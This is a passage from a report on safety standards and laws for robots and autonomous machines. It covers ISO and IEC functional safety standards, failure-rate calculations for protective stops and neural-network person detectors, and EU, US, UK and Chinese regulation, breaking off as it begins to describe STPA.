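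Dividing the work between frontier AI rules and sector regulators still fails if the sector regulators do not do their part. Aviation had strict limits and an experienced regulator, but Boeing's MCAS flight-control software still entered service with a serious flaw. It would have been a better remedy for Boeing and the regulator to apply their own methods properly than to add frontier AI rules.

The case for leaving robots to other rules is weakest for robot foundation models. Figure's Helix is too small to meet the frontier thresholds but general enough to choose its own actions in a kitchen, where limits on a robot's force and its distance from people do not cover every danger. If a robot running Helix handed a knife to a toddler and the child was hurt, none of the three state laws would require Figure to report the injury or to have tested for that risk beforehand. Product safety law might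 require this, but its usual methods work best when the manufacturer can list in advance what the machine will do.

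## What robot safety standards cover and what they assume

Product safety depends heavily on technical standards, in which committees of manufacturers, regulators and researchers agree on how to make a kind of machine safe. Most are voluntary, although a law or contract may give a manufacturer good reason to follow one. The main robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Many evolved from standards for factory machinery, so they suit a machine that does a known job in a known place among trained adults.

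### From a list of hazards to a protective stop

ISO 12100 sets out the method that most machine safety standards share. The designer first defines the machine's limits, such as its purpose, its users, the space it moves through and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides which risks are too high.

Under ISO 12100, designers should first remove a hazard if they can, then add guards or protective devices, and only then warn people about any remaining danger. Warnings come last because they work only if people read and remember them. Designers repeat these steps after each change, because a new guard may create a new place to trap a finger.

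Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes next to a wall, and a worker sometimes steps in to straighten one. The arm could crush the worker against the wall. The best solution would be to move the arm so that its furthest reach is at least 50 centimetres from the wall, the gap that ISO 13854 gives for an adult's body. If the room is too small, the engineer can place a laser scanner near the floor and connect it to a protective stop, which halts the arm when the scanner detects something inside a set zone. Floor markings and training then deal with the remaining risks, such as someone leaning in above the scanner's beam.

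A protective stop works automatically, whereas an emergency stop requires someone to press a button. The arm shouldn't start again just because the scanner's zone is empty, since the worker may have moved behind the arm, out of the scanner's range. Someone who can see the whole area has to reset the arm.

The protective stop is a safety function, which the IEC defines as a function meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). This definition assumes that the machine has a safe state, as a bolted-down arm usually does.

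### How often the stop may fail

A protective stop is useful only if it works when someone enters the robot's work area, so engineers set a limit on how often it may fail. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both scales count only dangerous failures, meaning those that would leave the arm moving when it should stop, and exclude faults that stop it needlessly.

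| Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, at the worst end of the range | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | None | 4 |

An engineer using ISO 13849 chooses a level by considering how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The box-stacking arm could cause a serious injury and workers are often near it, but it moves slowly enough for them to step back, so it requires level d. It would require level e if workers could not escape.

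The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, made level d the default for a robot's safety functions. Part 1 of the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a test of the maximum force that a robot in the less powerful class can exert.

The failure rate of the whole stop function is roughly the sum of the rates of its parts. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 8 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, the safety controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ times, and the circuit that cuts the motor power 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within level d.

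Engineers often reach a high level by using two ordinary circuits, either of which can stop the arm. Let each fail dangerously λ times an hour, and let someone test both every T hours. The chance that a particular circuit fails between tests is about λT, so the chance that both do is about (λT)². Dividing by T gives the rate per hour:

(λT)² / T = λ²T.

If λ is 10⁻⁵ and T is 1,000 hours, the pair fails about 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a hundred times less often than one circuit. This assumes that the circuits fail independently. If 2% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in the cabinet, these add another 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is still within level d, but most of it now comes from shared causes. (ISO 13849 also has rules about a circuit's structure and self-tests, so the arithmetic alone doesn't earn a level.)

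These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. Programming errors instead cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do, until someone changes the design. The standards address such errors by requiring careful development, including written specifications, reviews and tests.

### A reliable circuit with an unreliable detector

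Suppose an engineer replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The stop circuit fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The network misses one person in a thousand, and ten people an hour walk up to the arm. The expected number of misses is

10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 an hour,

or one every hundred hours. Adding the circuit's failures brings the total to 0.010001 an hour. Improving the circuit from level d to level e would make it ten times as reliable, yet it would reduce the total by less than a hundredth of one per cent.

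The stop circuit's failure rate doesn't measure how often the network misses people. If the network misses someone crouching in dark clothes, the stop circuit never receives a signal, even though the camera, processor and circuit are all working correctly.

A miss doesn't always lead to an injury, since the arm may be moving away or the person may step back. The camera also takes many images a second, which gives the network several chances to detect the person. These chances aren't independent, though, because a person who is hard to recognise in one image will probably be hard to recognise in the next.

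To match the circuit, the network could miss at most one person in ten million. This would be very hard to show by testing. If a detector makes no mistakes in n trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The network would therefore have to be tested on 30 million people with no mistakes, which would take more than 340 years at ten people an hour.

Adding a second neural network to detect people helps less than adding a second circuit, because networks trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes. If two networks each missed one person in a thousand and their misses were independent, they would both miss one person in a million. If they shared even a tenth of their misses, they would both miss one person in 10,000, or one every thousand hours at a rate of ten people an hour. A camera and a laser scanner would probably share fewer misses.

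IEC 61508 has a second table, for safety functions needed no more than once a year, which gives failures per use instead of per hour. In that table, one failure in a thousand uses falls within SIL 2. A detector with that miss rate, used once a year, would miss someone about once in a thousand years. The box-stacking arm needs its detector ten times an hour, so the table doesn't apply and can't be used to show that this miss rate is good enough.

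Traditional factory sensors avoid most of this problem because they don't have to recognise anything. A light curtain, a row of parallel light beams, reacts to any object that blocks a beam. Its manufacturer specifies the smallest object it will detect and can check this with a rod of that width. But it can't distinguish a box from a person. That is fine for a robot arm that should stop for both, but not for a household robot that has to pick up the box and keep away from the person.

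### Standards for each kind of machine

ISO 12100 applies to machines in general. Other standards, called type-C standards, each cover one kind of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from ISO 12100, designers who follow the type-C standard use its requirements instead. The table is current as of late 2026.

| Machine | Standard and status | Scope | Main requirement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
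| Industrial robots | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2; published in 2025 | Workplaces that exclude the public | Reliable safety functions, plus limits on contact or distance | Homes, children and robots that travel |
| Driverless trucks | ISO 3691-4; published, 2023 edition | Automated trucks in factories and warehouses | Detecting people in the truck's path and stopping | Situations that scanners handle badly; self-balancing machines |
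| Personal care and service robots | ISO 13482; 2014 edition in use, revision awaiting final approval | Robots outside industry and medicine | Risk assessment, including physical contact with people | Few agreed limits or tests for working closely with people |
| Consumer robots | UL 3300; published | Robots for service, education, communication and entertainment | Protection from electric shock, fire and moving parts | Whether the robot chooses a sensible action |
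| Robotic mowers | IEC 60335-2-107; published, amended since 2017 | Battery-powered robotic lawnmowers | Blades that stop when someone lifts or tips the mower, and tests with a foot-shaped probe | Tests designed around people, not hedgehogs |
| Humanoids and other self-balancing robots | ISO 25785-1; committee draft | Workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | To be settled | Homes, and any workplace until publication |

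ISO 10218 is the most developed of these standards and makes the clearest assumptions. Its introduction describes a workplace where the public is excluded and everyone allowed in is a working adult. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. A specialist called an integrator adds the gripper, decides where people may stand and assesses the risks. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes the same split between the robot's manufacturer and the integrator. A household robot has no integrator, so its manufacturer has to anticipate the conditions in the different homes where it will be used.

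The 2025 edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that safety isn't a property of a model.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists uses that part 1 excludes, including consumer products, service robots, medical robots, military robots and anything that flies. The draft for self-balancing robots also excludes flying robots. The champion-level racing drones described earlier therefore fall outside both standards, and outside frontier AI laws, so aviation rules have to cover them.

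Driverless trucks have to detect people on their own. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, warns that safety scanners cannot deal with every situation a moving machine encounters. INRS concludes that safety still depends heavily on employers, who must keep routes clear, put up signs and train their staff. American standards also give employers part of the job. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that a document on the responsibilities of companies using mobile robots completed the US series in September. These measures suit a warehouse better than a supermarket, where it is impossible to train every visitor.

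ISO 13482 comes closest to covering robots in homes and public places. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a revision that covers personal and commercial service robots and addresses physical contact with people. The revision was still awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), so the 2014 edition remains in use.

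The 2014 edition covers robots that carry people, but the draft revision in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) has no requirements for carrying people or for taking part in road traffic. A delivery robot would need other rules for crossing streets.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a broader objection from the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but doesn't set limits or propose test methods for the complexities of robots and people working together. Lee also objects that it has no enforcement mechanism, but this is less convincing, since enforcement is normally left to the law. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two manufacturers could assess the same risk, reach opposite conclusions and both believe they had followed the standard.

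The mower standard is much more specific because a mower has one job and one main hazard. An engineer can lift the mower and time how long the blades take to stop. Rasmussen and colleagues found that mowers can also harm hedgehogs, which tests designed to protect people don't measure. They propose adding a test with dummy hedgehogs, which would keep the same general method.

### A walking robot has no simple off switch

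The engineering association IEEE (2025) found in a report on humanoids that most existing robot standards assume a machine is fixed or statically stable, meaning it stays upright without power. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe but causes a humanoid to collapse, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026).

Engineers divide stops into three categories. In category 0, the machine loses power at once. In category 1, it comes to a controlled halt and then loses power. In category 2, it halts but keeps its power. A humanoid could use category 2 to stand still, but it would then be relying on its balance controller when something may have gone wrong. With category 1, it could sit or kneel before losing power, but this takes time and needs clear floor space.

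The proposal that led to ISO 25785-1 explains why humanoids in factories had no suitable safety standard. According to ISO, the truck standard excludes self-balancing machines, the industrial robot standard doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard doesn't apply in industry.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was at the committee draft stage in mid-2026. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, but not robots that a person steers continuously or robots in homes. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robotics supplier that belongs to the working group. If the group keeps to that timetable, the standard will appear in about mid-2028.

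Manufacturers aren't waiting for new standards before they ship humanoids. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 in 2026. Buyers also have to work out which standard applies. Le Fil Robotique points out that this depends on how they use the robot, so the same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. ISO is developing a standard for requirements that industrial and service robots share, but lists it as only a working draft.

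### Standards for machines that perceive and learn

The field called safety of the intended functionality deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as one that fails to detect a pedestrian. The main standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles.

Developers using ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. They look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual obstacle, that lead to dangerous behaviour. They then improve the vehicle or restrict where it may drive, and test it on the road and in simulation to find dangerous situations nobody had thought of. They need to argue, with support from these tests, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Cruise crash, in which another car first threw the pedestrian into the driverless car's path,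 shows why the search for unknown situations matters.

A mower manufacturer could use the method in ISO 21448, treating a hedgehog too low for the sensors to detect as a triggering condition. But that standard is for road vehicles, and the mower standard does not require manufacturers to follow it.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument in which the developer makes claims, such as "the vehicle yields to people on crossings", and supports them with reasons and evidence. An independent assessor checks the argument against a long list of topics, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and what happens after an accident. UL 4600 deals mainly with vehicles that have no human driver, though its principles could apply to other autonomous products. It doesn't set a maximum number of accidents or undetected pedestrians,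 which makes it adaptable to new machines but leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, focuses on AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, evidence that the training and test data suit those requirements, test results, and monitoring after release. For example, a developer whose pedestrian detector must work at night would need to show that the data include enough people at night, in varied clothing and weather. Its table of contents also lists the use of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, in developing AI systems (ISO, 2024). ISO has begun work on a successor, but *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* limits it to road vehicles in series production and excludes mopeds. A humanoid or mower would be outside its scope.

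Machine learning has received less attention in the standards for other machinery. A technical report from ISO (2021) describes how to include machine learning in an ISO 12100 risk assessment if the system acts within specific limits. According to the scope listed by AI Standards Hub, a database of AI standards, the report excludes systems that act beyond those limits with unpredictable results. It also excludes AI in safety-related sensors and controls, so it would not cover the camera network on the box-stacking arm.

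### How to certify a learned controller

A manufacturer can ask an independent organisation to certify that a product meets a standard. Certifying a learned controller is difficult because established functional safety standards don't address AI or, in some cases, forbid it. The best general guide is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

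The report sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For Class II, they cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify further methods, such as additional tests, to cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

It then considers how closely the AI is connected to a safety function. The examples below apply its levels to robots.

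| Usage level | Connection to the safety function | Example | If the AI is Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A camera network that orders a protective stop | No suitable methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports when a scanner's window is dirty | No suitable methods known |
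| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A program that helps engineers design the stop | No suitable methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An arm controller that often moves towards people and so triggers the stop more often | No suitable methods known |
| D | Separate from the safety function and unable to affect it | A speech program on its own processor | Existing methods apply |

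At levels A to C, the AI must finish learning before anyone uses it. Level D also allows AI that keeps learning during use, because its mistakes cannot disable the safety function.

Simple controllers fit this scheme well. The Bureau of Indian Standards text places a model in Class I when engineers set its parameters by hand, as they often can for logical rules and simple linear functions, because reviewers can check the engineers' reasoning. A mower with four on-off sensors, for bumps, lifting, tilting and low battery, has only 16 combinations of readings, so an engineer can test them all. Swift's drone-control network has 31 numerical inputs, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10³¹ combinations, too many to test.

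A trained network is normally deterministic, giving the same output each time it receives the same input, as a hand-written rule does, but nobody can check every input or read the reasons for the output. A simple rule can also be unsafe. People could read the rule in Boeing's MCAS flight-control software, but it still responded wrongly when a sensor was faulty. Standards make it easier to verify that a rule-based controller follows its specification, but the specification may not cover hazards that its writers failed to list.

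Small networks fall in between. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a computer to prove that certain networks for preventing aircraft collisions, with 300 neurons each, met particular requirements over whole ranges of inputs. Swift's control network has 256 neurons in its hidden layers, so a similar proof may be feasible. That could move a small controller from Class III to Class II. But proving that the network never commands more than a certain thrust wouldn't show that the drone will avoid hitting a person.

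When a robot's controller is a large network, it is usually more practical to leave the controller uncertified and certify a separate safety function that limits what it can do. Generative Bionics, an Italian humanoid company, takes this approach with its Gene.01 robot, whose safety-critical control systems are independent of its AI, according to Robotics & Automation News. Its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the design works.

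Running a learned arm controller on its own processor may not separate it enough to take it out of level C, because the way it moves the arm determines how often the arm needs to stop. An engineer can argue for putting the controller at level D by designing a stop that would be reliable enough however often the controller triggered it. A humanoid's balance controller is harder to separate, since the robot relies on it to stay upright while stopping.

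ISO and IEC are now turning the guidance into a series called TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used to develop either. The British standards body BSI says the series will also consider how security threats can affect safety. Comments on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. According to a talk abstract from the functional safety company exida, the work is taking longer than expected, the proposed methods may not be adequate, and engineers may have yet to discover the crucial ones.

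### Whether contact safety is solved

Alt and colleagues claim that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact, which suggests that contact safety is solved and only the robot's decisions lack safeguards. That is roughly true of a fixed arm that moves identical boxes among adults, because engineers can certify the parts that enforce its limits on speed and distance.

Contact safety still has large gaps for most other robots. The force limits come from tests on adults, no published ISO standard is dedicated to humanoids that may fall on someone, and the scanners on driverless trucks don't work in every situation.

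The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also includes incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards a robot's designer has to address, so a manufacturer following it would have good reason to consider which objects its robot gives to a child. Car developers have more detailed guidance on such decisions in ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

Household robots lack an agreed way to test their decisions. Suppose a laboratory tested handovers with 50 objects, four kinds of recipient and ten household situations, or 2,000 combinations. To be 95% confident that the robot chooses wrongly less than once in a thousand handovers for each combination, the laboratory would need about 3,000 faultless trials of each, or six million in total. It could test a sample of the combinations instead, but it would have to assume that the robot treats the untested ones similarly. This is reasonable for a robot with a fixed rule against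 handing over blades, provided that it can recognise a blade. It is much less reasonable for a learned model, which may refuse to hand over a kitchen knife but not a pair of scissors.

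## Which laws apply to autonomous machines

Which laws apply to an autonomous machine depends mostly on what it is for and where people use it. The same small neural network could come under machinery law in a mower, aviation law in a drone and no product safety law in a weapon. If a company wants to sell a robot mower in the EU with a small network trained to steer around flower beds, the company's duties depend heavily on whether that network also stops the blades.

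### Before the mower goes on sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the mower's risks, meet essential safety requirements, keep technical documents for ten years and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product complies with EU law. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the mower meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that the mower is safe.

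Several of the requirements suit a mower well. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed area or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, such as an intruder's attempt to disable the lift sensor. The manufacturer has to consider risks to pets, such as a neighbour's cat, but probably not to wild animals, such as hedgehogs, because the safety requirements protect domestic animals and the environmental requirements apply only to a few kinds of machine.

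Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes robot mowers. The Regulation excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for radio or low-voltage equipment, such as a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. Those rules require the vacuum to be safe but have no detailed provisions on autonomy. A humanoid that vacuums, cooks and carries laundry is harder to classify, because the Regulation does not define "household appliance".

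### Safety functions that learn

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but for six categories the Regulation always requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to do this work. Two of these categories concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Both apply regardless of the system's number of parameters or training compute.

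| Version of the mower | Notified body required? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A lift switch stops the blades, and a network only chooses the route | No | No |
| A trained network stops the blades and does not change after sale | Disputed | Only if a notified body is required |
| A network stops the blades and keeps learning in the garden | Yes | Yes |

The middle case matters most because companies usually stop training, or "freeze", a network before they sell it. The EU Regulation's introductory recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, which suggests that it is exempt. But the recitals justify outside assessment partly on the grounds that learning systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a frozen network. Intertek (2025) argues that the test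 concerns what a system can do and not only when it learns, but Intertek sells testing services and would benefit from a broad interpretation.

The Commission is writing a non-binding guide that may help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions as of October 2026. A manufacturer can avoid the question by using a conventional switch to stop the blades, which would often be the safer design anyway.

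If the mower does keep learning, the manufacturer must assess how its behaviour is likely to change. The control system must keep the mower within its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine. The mower must also record the data behind its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act has rules for AI in products as well as for general-purpose models. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

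The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products governed by sector-specific laws instead. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

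The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These equivalent requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, for about 18 months from January 2027, a learning mower will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

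The Omnibus also postponed the Act's own requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that remain directly under the Act.

The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. A mower's steering network might still count, since a steering error could send the mower over someone's foot. But the mower would not be high-risk, because the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only when the learned system performs a safety function. A robot arm controller that decides what to hand to a toddler could fall outside the high-risk rules for the same reason.

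Military machines are largely outside both laws. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for the military or the police. Neither law's requirements therefore apply to a guidance module on an attack drone. A police patrol robot may be excluded from the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act still applies to ordinary law enforcement.

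### After the sale and after an injury

A manufacturer that learns its mower does not comply with the Machinery Regulation must fix, withdraw or recall the mower, and must tell the authorities at once if it poses a risk. The mower must keep a record of each new version of its safety software for five years. An owner who modifies a mower for personal use does not take on the manufacturer's duties, even if the change makes it more dangerous.

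Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) describes several other EU laws that apply to home robots. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to notify the authorities when they learn that a consumer product has killed or seriously injured someone. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required them to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer would therefore have to report a flaw that strangers were using to drive a robot vacuum around a home, even if nobody got hurt.

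If the mower injures a child, the family can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, provided the mower reached the market after 9 December 2026. The family does not have to prove that the company was careless, but it must show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive treats software as a product, so a badly trained network can be the defect even if every mechanical part works.

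Osborne Clarke explains that courts will presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A clear example would be a robot mower whose blades kept spinning after someone lifted it. It would be harder to prove a defect in a robot that smoothly handed a knife to a toddler. A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the toddler's family would still have to show that a defect was likely.

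The mower's records might help, but the Machinery Regulation gives the family no right to see them. It requires the manufacturer to keep the safety data for one year, "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. The new directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, so the family may have to sue to find out what the mower detected.

### Five agencies in the United States

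In the United States, a robot's federal regulator depends mainly on where and how people use it.

| Agency | Machines | Rules specific to robots or automation | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Robots at work | None; employers have a general duty to prevent serious hazards, and must guard machines and cut their power for maintenance | Employers, within 8 hours of a death or 24 hours of a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
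| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Robots at home | None; general powers over unsafe products | Companies, within 24 hours of learning of a possible serious defect or unreasonable risk |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Cars and trucks on public roads | A crash-reporting order for automated driving, plus general vehicle standards | Companies, within five days of a serious crash |
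| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical robots | Some, such as those for powered exoskeletons | Manufacturers, usually within 30 days of learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Drones | Rules on pilots, registration and remote identification | Pilots, within 10 days of a serious injury or significant property damage |

The CPSC's mandatory standard for walk-behind lawnmowers requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. A robot mower has no handle, so its manufacturer mainly follows voluntary standards and the general duty to report dangerous products.

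Some robots don't fit clearly within any agency's authority. If a serving robot spills hot soup on a waiter, OSHA can investigate the employer. If it spills the soup on a customer, OSHA generally has no role, and the CPSC may not consider a machine sold to restaurants a consumer product. The customer would probably have to sue under state law. States also regulate many sidewalk delivery robots.

Recent federal proposals have focused on cars. Perlo and colleagues describe AV STEP, a proposed programme in which approved companies would share information about how they develop, test and oversee automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require automated car makers to prepare a safety case. No comparable federal safety law for home robots appears to have passed by early December 2026.

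Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, has urged US policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique. Voluntary standards can change faster than legislation, but Agility would also have a say in writing them.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK government consulted in 2025 on whether to recognise the EU's new machinery requirements or introduce its own equivalents. Osborne Clarke notes that Britain's main product liability law, from 1987, does not address AI or software, although the Law Commission is reviewing it. Connected robots already have to meet basic security requirements, such as a ban on shared default passwords. Britain has gone further with cars, where the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible while the car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues consider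 this a useful precedent for other robots, but note that household robots have no similar body of law to build on.

In February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework organises the standards that China has or plans to write, but doesn't itself limit a robot's speed or force. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, though the government can make them mandatory.

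China's robot makers are expanding quickly. One of them, Galbot, already has robots running shops around the clock. Its chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, described Beijing's priorities as large-scale deployment and commercialisation, according to MLex (2026). Zhao is not a regulator, so these remarks are limited evidence of how strictly China will enforce safety rules.

### Two claims from a 2025 gap analysis

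In *Embodied AI*, Perlo and colleagues examined US, EU and UK policies for 12 kinds of risk. Few of the robots they were concerned with were in use, so they assessed the rules for three related technologies: traditional robots, automated vehicles and software agents. They found that policies were strongest on physical harm and on risks involving information, such as loss of privacy. They also found a serious lack of policy, across all three technologies, on job losses, inequality and people's emotional attachment to robots.

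Even for physical harm, they identified three important gaps. Regulators had no suitable way to certify robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. There were few reliable tests of what such robots can do. The rules on monitoring robots after sale were unclear.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer assesses its own machine unless it belongs to one of 25 listed categories. Six of these always require assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. The other 19, which include chainsaws and certain presses, require it only if the manufacturer has not followed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Perlo and colleagues are therefore wrong about most machines when they write that notified bodies test whether machines meet the safety requirements. Many robots will reach the market with less outside testing than they assumed, which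 strengthens the case for better certification.

They also claim, wrongly, that EU law is contradictory about how long a robot's records must be kept. The Machinery Regulation requires one year and the AI Act at least six months, so a manufacturer that keeps its records for a year meets both requirements. The Omnibus has since removed the direct overlap, and the Commission must now include record-keeping in the requirements it adds to the Machinery Regulation.

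The Regulation requires that it always be possible to correct a learning machine. Perlo and colleagues ask what counts as correction, since the Regulation does not specify whether it means stopping a movement, sending new software or something else. A later software update would not protect someone the robot is about to hit.

### What incident reports miss

Suppose an automated car and a home robot each break a child's ankle in the United States. If the child needs hospital treatment, the car's operator must report the crash to NHTSA within five days, even if it thinks the car was not at fault. The robot's manufacturer must report to the CPSC only if it has information suggesting a serious defect or an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer might reasonably conclude that the child ran into the robot and that there was nothing to report.

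If each company assesses only its own robots' injuries, a common problem could go unnoticed. Suppose ten companies have each sold 20,000 home robots whose vision networks sometimes fail to recognise a crawling baby. If one robot in 10,000 injures a baby each year, each company learns of about two injuries a year and may treat them as isolated accidents. A regulator that received every report would see about 20 and could look for a shared cause.

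The CPSC also collects injury records from a sample of hospitals, which can reveal accidents that companies never report. But like the workplace injury records, they contain little about a robot's software, so they are of limited use for finding controller faults.

NHTSA's reporting order for automated cars covers only crashes, so companies need not report a car that drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anything. It also does not require them to report the total distance their cars have driven, which makes it hard to calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

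The EU requires reports of serious accidents with home robots, but has trouble using injury data when it decides which machines need outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to consider accident records, including the European Injury Database, which covers injuries outside work. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a study it commissioned on accidents with high-risk machinery could not use that database because the data were incompatible, so the study focuses on accidents at work. National officials and industry representatives also asked for the cause of each accident, particularly whether the machine was at fault.

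Until the Commission can use data from homes, machines that mainly injure factory workers will be more likely to face stricter rules than machines that mainly injure children in gardens. The planned AI requirements will not provide that data for most home robots, because the duty to report serious incidents will apply only to high-risk systems. A mower that uses a neural network only to choose its route will not count as high-risk.

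## Engineering and policy proposals for the uncovered risks

Existing standards and laws deal poorly with accidents in which no part fails, and with robots that choose their own actions. Engineers already have methods that help with the first problem and partly with the second, and most need little computation. Policy proposals are less developed, and some could burden makers of harmless devices.

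### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers using older methods mostly look for parts that might fail. According to STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls don't keep its behaviour within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. These controls include managers, procedures and regulators as well as software.

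The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that installed anti-theft devices to disable any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's motion triggered the devices, which all worked as designed and disabled the cars. The cars then blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a way to look for such problems in advance. It has four steps:

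1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
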